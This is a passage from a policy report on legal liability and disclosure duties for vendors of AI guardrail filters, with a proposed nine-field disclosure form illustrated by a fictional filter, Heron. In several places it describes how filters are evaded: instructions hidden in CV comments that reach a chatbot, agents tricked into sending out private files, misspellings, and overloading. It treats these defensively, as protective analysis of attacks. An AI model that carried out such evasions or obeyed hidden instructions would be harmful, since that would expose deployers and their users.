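Under the directive, the hardware shop's customer with damaged lungs could claim compensation. The shop could not claim for sales lost to false alarms, because the EU wanted to compensate people rather than companies and left out purely economic losses. The shop would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on other national law. An applicant whom the filter wrongly blocked could not claim lost wages under the directive, and discrimination by itself is not a ground for compensation. She could claim if, for example, abuse that the filter let through caused her a recognised psychological injury.

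The shop may still recover some money indirectly. If it assembled the chatbot from a model and a filter, it may count as the chatbot's manufacturer, and the customer could sue the shop, the filter's vendor or both. After paying her, the shop could seek a contribution from the vendor under national law. (If the vendor is a small enough business, it can have the shop waive this right in their contract.)

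The vendor would have a defence if the shop's own design made the chatbot defective, for instance because the shop had set the filter's threshold far too loose. But an "as is" clause would not protect the vendor or the shop from the customer's claim, because a contract can't limit what they owe her under the directive.

Vendors also remain responsible for filters they can still update. If a bad update makes a filter defective, or the vendor fails to supply an update needed to keep it safe, the vendor can't avoid liability by arguing that the filter was fine when first sold.

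The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive can force a vendor to disclose its error rates, but only after someone sues. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the vendor proves otherwise. A vendor that had tested its filter in eight languages and published none of the results might therefore have to give them to an injured customer's lawyer.

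### Whether a missed message is a security vulnerability

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security rules for hardware and software products. It would cover the recruitment company's filter if the company installed it on its own servers. A filter that runs only on the vendor's servers is probably a service outside the Act, even though the liability directive treats it as a product.

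Most of the Act applies from December 11, 2027, when manufacturers will have to give users the information listed in Annex II. SpringLex's *Annex II Information and Instructions to the User* begins with the manufacturer's contact details, a contact point for reporting vulnerabilities, and enough information to identify the product. The annex also requires manufacturers to disclose known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the product could create significant cybersecurity risks.

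According to *What Your Software Users Need to Know*, a guide to the annex, manufacturers must also explain how to turn off automatic security updates and give developers who build a component into their own products the security information they need. Both would be useful to the recruitment company. With automatic updates off, it could test each new version of the filter before installing it.

A separate reporting duty has applied since September 11, 2026, and covers products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform affected users.

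The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A flaw in a filter that lets someone trick an agent into sending out private files fits this definition well. A model's accidental advice to mix bleach with descaler doesn't, because nobody is attacking the system. Many guardrail failures fall somewhere between these two examples.

If every successful attack on a filter counted as a reportable incident, vendors would be filing reports constantly. The hardware chain's filter misses 100 harmful messages in every million. Even if only a tenth of those came from attackers, the vendor would have to report ten incidents per million messages, and the authorities would learn little from them.

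Reporting a miss makes more sense when an attacker can repeat it. Suppose the recruitment company's filter checks the main text of a CV but not the comments in the file, which the chatbot also reads. An instruction in a comment would get through every time, and the vendor could fix this flaw. If applicants were already exploiting it, the vendor would have a good reason to report it and tell its customers. The vendor might object that an applicant who copied a trick from the internet is not the kind of malicious attacker lawmakers had in mind, and the definition leaves room for that argument.

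### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never enforced it. xAI challenged the law in court with the US Justice Department's support, and a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement in April 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. The governor signed a narrower replacement in May.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. From January 1, 2027, developers of this software must give each deployer:

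- its intended uses and any known harmful or inappropriate ones
- the kinds of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows
- its known limitations, including circumstances in which nobody should use it
- instructions for using and monitoring it, and for human review of its results.

The deployer must be able to understand this documentation, but it need not include error rates. A duty to disclose "known limitations" also doesn't require the developer to look for unknown ones. A vendor that had never tested its filter on people writing in a second language could truthfully list no limitations for those users. The Massachusetts jury instructions are stricter because they also cover risks that reasonable testing would have revealed.

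Colorado's law deals better with updates. A developer must notify each deployer, within a reasonable time, of any update likely to materially affect performance, including a change to the default settings. Public release notes are enough only if the developer also tells each deployer about them directly, so a dated log like Google's for Model Armor would not be enough by itself.

But the filter's vendor may not be a "developer". The definition includes a company that makes a component intended or marketed for use in the covered software, unless a customer added the component without the company's actual knowledge. A vendor that makes a filter specifically for the recruitment company's tool would probably count, but one that sells a general filter online without asking what customers use it for probably would not. This gives vendors a reason not to ask, even though they can't give a helpful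 warning without knowing how the filter is used.

A vendor that counts as a developer could still dispute its duties. The documentation duty concerns software "developed by the developer", and the vendor developed only a component. The law also excludes content moderation and cybersecurity from the decisions it covers. The vendor could invoke those exclusions, but they seem ill-suited to a filter that removes job applications, because a blocked applicant may never be considered.

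Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a problem first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time, the department will probably investigate few vendors.

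The department published interim draft rules on October 6, 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules. The department had said only that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this statement does not bind the department. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations wanted stronger rules. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to take effect on January 1.

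### A Senate bill and a White House accord

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue the developer of an AI system that causes harm, including for failing to warn users adequately. The bill describes AI systems broadly enough that a filter could count as one, so someone injured after a filter fails to catch harmful content might be able to sue its vendor directly.

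Under the bill, as under existing state law, a vendor would have to judge which risks call for a warning and defend that judgment after an injury. The bill would not list specific facts to publish. This duty would cover more guardrails than Colorado's law does, because it would apply whether or not the filter influenced a decision about someone's job or loan.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

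A vendor that sells only guardrails and has not joined the accord has no obligations under it. Google, Meta and Nvidia supply guardrails, so their auditors might examine those products. But an auditor can check that a company has a process for testing its filter without publishing the test results.

### The same filter at the hardware shop

The five-person hardware shop has fewer rights to information than the recruitment company, because these laws mostly regulate according to what the customer's product does, and a chatbot that answers questions about paint is not a high-risk use. The recruitment company also probably has engineers who can test a filter, which the shop lacks.

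| Law | Filter in the recruitment tool | Filter in the shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Vendor must agree in writing what information it will supply, from December 2027 | No duty to supply information |
| EU product liability directive | Vendor may have to give a court its test results, but not in a claim for lost wages alone | Vendor may have to give a court its test results if a customer is injured |
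| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerabilities now and security information from December 2027, if the filter is installed software | The same |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Known limitations and material updates from January 2027, if the vendor counts as a developer | No duty to supply information |

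## A proposed disclosure standard, with a worked example

Even without a law requiring vendors to publish their miss rates, a form with the same nine fields for every product would show buyers what each vendor had left out.

Vendors could build on the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with each trained model, listing its intended uses, the uses to avoid, its threshold, and its error rates for different groups of people. People later used the same name for the disclosures about hospital software.

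"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one of which describes a product much like a guardrail, a classifier that scores how toxic an online comment is. The card lists fully automated moderation as a use to avoid. It also compares an early version, which did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with a fairer later one. But a deployer couldn't work out from the card how many toxic comments the classifier would miss, because the only performance measure is a variant of the AUC.

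Nearly every popular AI model now has a model card, but many cards give little useful information about safety. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They found cards for 498 and safety-specific fields for 376. But developers often filled the safety sections with disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how they had tested the model or how it had failed. A disclosure form for guardrails therefore has to require these details.

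### The nine fields

1. **Harms covered, not covered and untested.** Azure AI Content Safety caught none of the harmful finance examples in one benchmark, because Microsoft had not built it to look for them. One sentence in this field would tell a bank so. Vendors should list untested harms too.
2. **Languages and media.** The vendor lists the languages it has tested, and whether the guardrail reads text, images, audio or attached files. Microsoft tested its filter in eight languages but advertised support for more than 100.
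3. **Miss rates and false alarm rates.** The vendor gives the test set, threshold, date and tester for each rate, and discloses any part it played in the test. Evolv allegedly helped design a test of its weapons scanner that it called independent.
4. **Known failure conditions.** Conditions that the danger itself can cause come first. Albin Laaperi's smoke alarm lost power because of the short circuit that started the fire.
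5. **Time-outs and outages.** The vendor states whether unchecked messages go through, as they do with Microsoft's built-in filter for OpenAI's models, and how to block them instead.
6. **Loosening or removing the guardrail.** Hobart was liable to Luis Liriano because nothing on its meat grinder warned people not to use it without the guard.
7. **Changes.** From January 2027, Colorado will require developers of some decision-making software to notify deployers of important updates. Google already lets customers of its filter test a new version before the old one retires.
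8. **Failures found after sale.** Several states require sellers to warn about dangers they discover later. In the arthritis drug case, the jury could fault Sterling for not writing to all doctors sooner.
9. **What the deployer must do and pass on.** In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc*, the asbestos supplier lost partly because it couldn't show that it had relied on its customer to warn anyone. The vendor should recommend specific actions, since advice to monitor patients more closely had only small, short-lived effects on doctors.

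### The form for an invented filter

Heron is a fictional text filter for customer service chatbots. Its vendor tested it on 1,000 harmful messages and 5,000 harmless ones. The table shows the version of the form for deployers and the basis for each field. "Law" means that a court or legislature has required something similar of at least some sellers, "evidence" means that research on warnings supports the field, and "proposal" means that the field has neither basis.

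| Field | Heron's entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Looks for threats, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, and requests for help making weapons or poisons. Does not look for dangerous advice given by accident. Untested on instructions hidden in documents. | Law for known gaps; proposal for untested harms |
| Languages and media | Tested on English and Spanish text. Accepts other languages, but untested. Does not read images or attachments. | Proposal |
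| Error rates | Version 3.2, default setting, tested by the vendor in October 2026. English: missed 10 of 800 harmful messages (1.25%) and flagged 32 of 4,000 harmless ones (0.8%). Spanish: missed 30 of 200 (15%) and flagged 28 of 1,000 (2.8%). | Proposal, but the vendor needs evidence for any rate it advertises |
| Failure conditions | Attackers can overload it with more than about 400 messages a second. It missed 18 of the 50 Spanish messages with deliberate misspellings. | Law |
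| Time-outs | After two seconds, the message goes through unchecked. Deployers can choose to block it instead. | Law |
| Loosening or removal | Loose setting: missed 3% in English and 30% in Spanish. With Heron off, the test chatbot answered 150 of the 1,000 harmful messages, compared with 12 with Heron on. | Law; evidence for putting the warning beside the control |
| Changes | Email 30 days before a new version, with old and new error rates. The old version stays available for 90 days. Urgent fixes take effect at once, with an email the same day. | Law for some software in Colorado; otherwise proposal |
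| Failures found later | Email to every deployer within three working days of confirming a serious gap. | Law for the warning; proposal for the deadline |
| Deployer's part | Use the strict setting for Spanish, which missed 6 of 200 harmful messages (3%) and flagged 90 of 1,000 harmless ones (9%). Tell users how to reach a person. | Law for passing on warnings; evidence for recommending a specific action |

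Most of the rules marked "law" come from cases about alarms, machines, drugs and asbestos, and a court might not apply them to a filter. The fields on languages and error rates have the least legal support, but deployers would probably find them the most useful.

A fixed form makes gaps easier to see. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar form for reporting tests of general-purpose AI models. Its sample card for one of Alibaba's models lists 63 languages but has only "N.A" under safety evaluations. A vendor could leave safety evaluations off an ordinary product page and few readers would notice.

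Disclosures for guardrails that control agents should also report delays, lost task completion and the extra work for human reviewers, as *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) recommends measuring all three. Vendors should also describe the attackers they tested against. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates controls on AI systems separately for different kinds of adversary, because a control that works against an ordinary user may fail against someone who can retrain the model. Describing the attackers matters most for guardrails that deployers can download and modify.

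### What a 4% miss rate means in Spanish

The vendor could truthfully advertise Heron's result in one line. Heron missed 40 of 1,000 harmful messages, or 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.0% to 5.4%.

Suppose a large phone company uses Heron and receives 100 harmful messages in Spanish every day. It would expect about 4 of them to get through based on the overall rate of 4%, but it should expect 15 based on the Spanish result. The test included only 200 harmful Spanish messages, so the confidence interval for the Spanish rate is wide, at about 11% to 21%, but even the low end means 11 misses a day. At the measured Spanish rate, the company should expect about 5,500 misses a year instead of the 1,500 that the overall rate implies.

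The confidence interval around 4% gives no hint of this. It reflects the luck of which messages ended up in the test, assuming that real traffic has the same mix of languages. In Heron's test, 80% of the harmful messages were in English:

0.8 × 1.25% + 0.2 × 15% = 4%

If the vendor had tested the same filter on 950 English messages and 50 Spanish ones, the miss rate would have been about 1.9%. The vendor could therefore halve its advertised miss rate by changing the mix of test messages, without improving the filter.

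A statistical guarantee can have the same weakness. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes how to tune a guardrail to let through as many harmless messages as possible while keeping its miss rate below a level the user chooses. The paper acknowledges that an average pass rate for harmless messages may hide different error rates for different groups of users. An average miss rate may hide such differences too. A guarantee that Heron misses less than 6% overall would not rule out a higher miss rate for the phone company's Spanish-speaking customers.

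Publishing separate rates for each language makes it harder to hide a weakness in an average, but vendors can still improve their scores by training on the test messages. Heron's miss rate could then fall almost to zero on those 1,000 messages while staying the same on all others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 AI companies it assessed adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

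An outside tester could keep most of the test messages secret and replace some every year. This would make the results harder to reproduce, so the tester should publish its method and a sample of the messages, and let a second tester see the rest.

A second test is worth having because testers often disagree. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 results for *Evaluation Cards*, a system that collects AI test results. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, they differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

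A volunteer who releases a free filter can't pay for these tests. Dhar and colleagues argue that a reporting standard should not force developers to run tests that need too much computing power. "Not tested" should therefore be an acceptable entry, as long as the developer puts it where a deployer will see it.

Small tests can also reveal large gaps. If a filter misses 15% of harmful Spanish messages, a test of 50 such messages has about a 99% chance of finding at least three misses. The result would be too imprecise to advertise, but it would give the developer enough reason to warn people or investigate further. A university or public body could maintain a shared test that any developer can use for free.

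Disclosure may also benefit developers. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

### The same limit as a caveat and as a warning

Many vendors would describe Heron's problem with Spanish like this:

> Performance may vary by language. Customers should conduct their own testing.

Both sentences are reasonable, but the phone company can't tell from them which language is the problem, how bad it is or what to do. A usable warning would be only a little longer:

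> In our October 2026 test, Heron missed 15% of harmful messages in Spanish and about 1% in English. If your customers write in Spanish, we recommend "Strict" for that language. Strict missed 3%, but it also blocked 9% of harmless messages.

The last sentence matters because the strict setting also raises more false alarms. The phone company receives about 100,000 Spanish messages a day. If one in a thousand is harmful, the strict setting would reduce its expected misses from 15 a day to 3, but raise its false alarms from about 2,800 to 9,000. The company might prefer to keep the default setting and add a second filter that works better in Spanish. The five-person hardware shop, with perhaps 20 Spanish messages a day, would get about two false alarms a day under the strict setting and could easily accept them.

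Customers of both businesses need a way, in Spanish, to report a harmful answer and reach a person, but neither business has to pass these figures on to them.

The shop's owner probably won't read a nine-row disclosure form, and clinicians reportedly ignored the model cards for hospital software. The vendor should therefore use the form as a source for shorter messages. When the owner selects Spanish during setup, the software can display the warning above, with the strict setting already on. When he connects the filter to his chatbot, it can display a message about the time-out. If he tries to choose the loose setting, it can show him that setting's miss rates.

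The full form is for people who compare products, such as the bank's test team, researchers and journalists. Reuel and colleagues took a similar approach in Evaluation Cards, which have one view for researchers and another for other readers. Mitchell and colleagues also suggested a slider for digital model cards, so that readers can see how performance changes with the threshold. A guardrail vendor could add a box where deployers enter their own traffic. The phone company would enter 100 harmful Spanish messages a day and see "about 15 missed" at the default setting and "about 3 missed" at the strict one.

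### Details that could help attackers

Heron's error rates show that harmful requests are more likely to get through in Spanish, and some attackers will use this. But an attacker can find the same weakness by sending a few requests in both languages, while a deployer that sees only a handful of harmful messages a month may never notice it. Keeping the Spanish rate secret would therefore hurt deployers more than attackers.

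A phrase that gets past the filter every time is different. It gives an attacker something to use at once, and the hardware shop doesn't need to know it to choose a safer setting. The vendor could release information in stages:

- The public sees which harms and languages the filter covers, its error rates, and whether messages go through during an outage.
- Deployers whose identity the vendor has checked also see how much traffic overloads the filter and which disguises work best against it.
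- The vendor withholds the exact method of an attack until it has fixed the weakness or a deadline has passed, perhaps 90 days.

The public version of Heron's form would therefore leave out the figure of 400 messages a second and the result for misspelled Spanish. Some attackers will get the deployers' version by posing as a business or working for one, so the vendor should not put a working attack in it.

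Anthropic and OpenAI used staged disclosure for a much more serious problem in December 2026. Each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Anthropic (2026), they told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They then publicly urged everyone to move faster to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods.

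People can follow that advice without knowing how the attacks work, just as the phone company can switch to the strict setting without seeing the messages that got past Heron. But without those details, outsiders can't judge for themselves how serious the problem is. A filter vendor also has a commercial reason to call an embarrassing weakness too dangerous to discuss. A fixed deadline would limit this, and so would letting an independent tester see whatever the vendor withholds.

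### Keeping the form up to date

A vendor could fill in the form honestly and later weaken it without saying so. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks and found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.

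Heron's vendor should therefore publish each new error rate beside the old one and keep earlier forms online. If version 3.3 misses 10% of harmful Spanish messages and 2% of English ones, deployers should be able to see that detection improved in Spanish and got worse in English. The vendor should also explain any change to the test, because an easier test can lower the error rate even if the filter hasn't improved. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) similarly proposes "living" cards for whole AI systems, on which developers record updates and the hazards they have fixed.

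Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. A promise to notify deployers "as appropriate" would let Heron's vendor decide each time whether to tell them anything. If the vendor instead promises 30 days' notice, deployers can check whether it kept the promise.

Public rankings could pressure vendors to do this. Wan and colleagues score AI companies out of 100 for transparency, including whether they publish a change log and disclose the effect of their safety measures. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The comparison is rough, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers assessed some companies for the first time. But several companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share.

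The index covers companies' flagship models, so a company could score well without publishing anything about its filter. Microsoft and Nvidia, which both supply guardrails, declined to take part. An index of guardrail vendors could use the nine fields as its indicators. It might work, since the three highest scorers in 2025 all sold mainly to businesses, as most guardrail vendors do.

### How vendors learn about new failures

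The vendor can't warn deployers about a failure it doesn't know about, and often a user or researcher will notice first. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws in AI products. One required four pieces of information and another as many as 20. Most recorded the model's name but had no standard field for its version or for how the person reporting the flaw had accessed it, both of which developers need to fix the problem. The paper also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

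The replacement form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. A reporter fills it in once and can send it to several developers, security agencies and databases. This would help with guardrails because many of them build on the same models, so a misspelling that gets past Heron may well get past other filters too.

A report about Heron should include the version, setting and language, and also the message itself unless it contains child sexual abuse material. Possessing or submitting such material can be illegal, even as evidence. Longpre and colleagues put a question about it at the start of their form and direct people to the proper authorities, but few existing systems give such guidance. A filter vendor that asks customers to send what the filter missed needs the same safeguard.

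Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their system leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so by default their system does not store reports.

When a deployer reports a problem to the vendor, other deployers who may have the same problem don't see the report. Under the proposed standard, the vendor would email them once it had confirmed a serious gap. Dhar and colleagues recommend that developers name the team that answers challenges to their published results and set deadlines for its replies. Lee, the developer who asked Microsoft whether its filter had become more accurate or just less sensitive, could then have expected an answer.

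### Whether honest figures increase liability

A vendor's lawyer might object to printing "missed 15% in Spanish" anywhere. If a filter failure injures a Spanish-speaking customer, her lawyer could use the form to prove the vendor knew about the problem.

The vendor knows its guardrail's limits once it sees the test results, and a court may order it to hand them over. If it has published a warning, it can at least argue that it told the deployer. Skipping the test is not safe either, because in Massachusetts a seller can be liable for risks that reasonable testing would have revealed.

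Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, go further and argue that thorough safety documentation reduces a developer's exposure to liability. They cite research on the nuclear industry, including interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of how a company manages risk can have this effect. However, that research covered companies' internal management, not the publication of failure rates.

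The argument about industry custom is more useful here. In 1932, a US court held a tugboat's owner liable for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugs didn't have one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. "Nobody else publishes miss rates" could likewise be a poor defence for a guardrail vendor. It would be weaker still if several competitors adopted the form, because that would show that publishing the rates is practical.

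The lawyer's worry is still partly justified. A vendor that reports the same 15% miss rate year after year, without improving the filter or changing its default setting for Spanish, creates a record of a danger it could have reduced. Under the EU's new liability rules, a warning would not excuse a defective filter.

Careful wording can also reduce the risk that a deployer will treat the published figure as a warranty. "Blocks 85% of harmful Spanish messages" sounds like a promise about the deployer's own traffic. The same result could be stated as "Missed 30 of 200 harmful Spanish messages in our October 2026 test," which describes only the test and tells the deployer its size and date.
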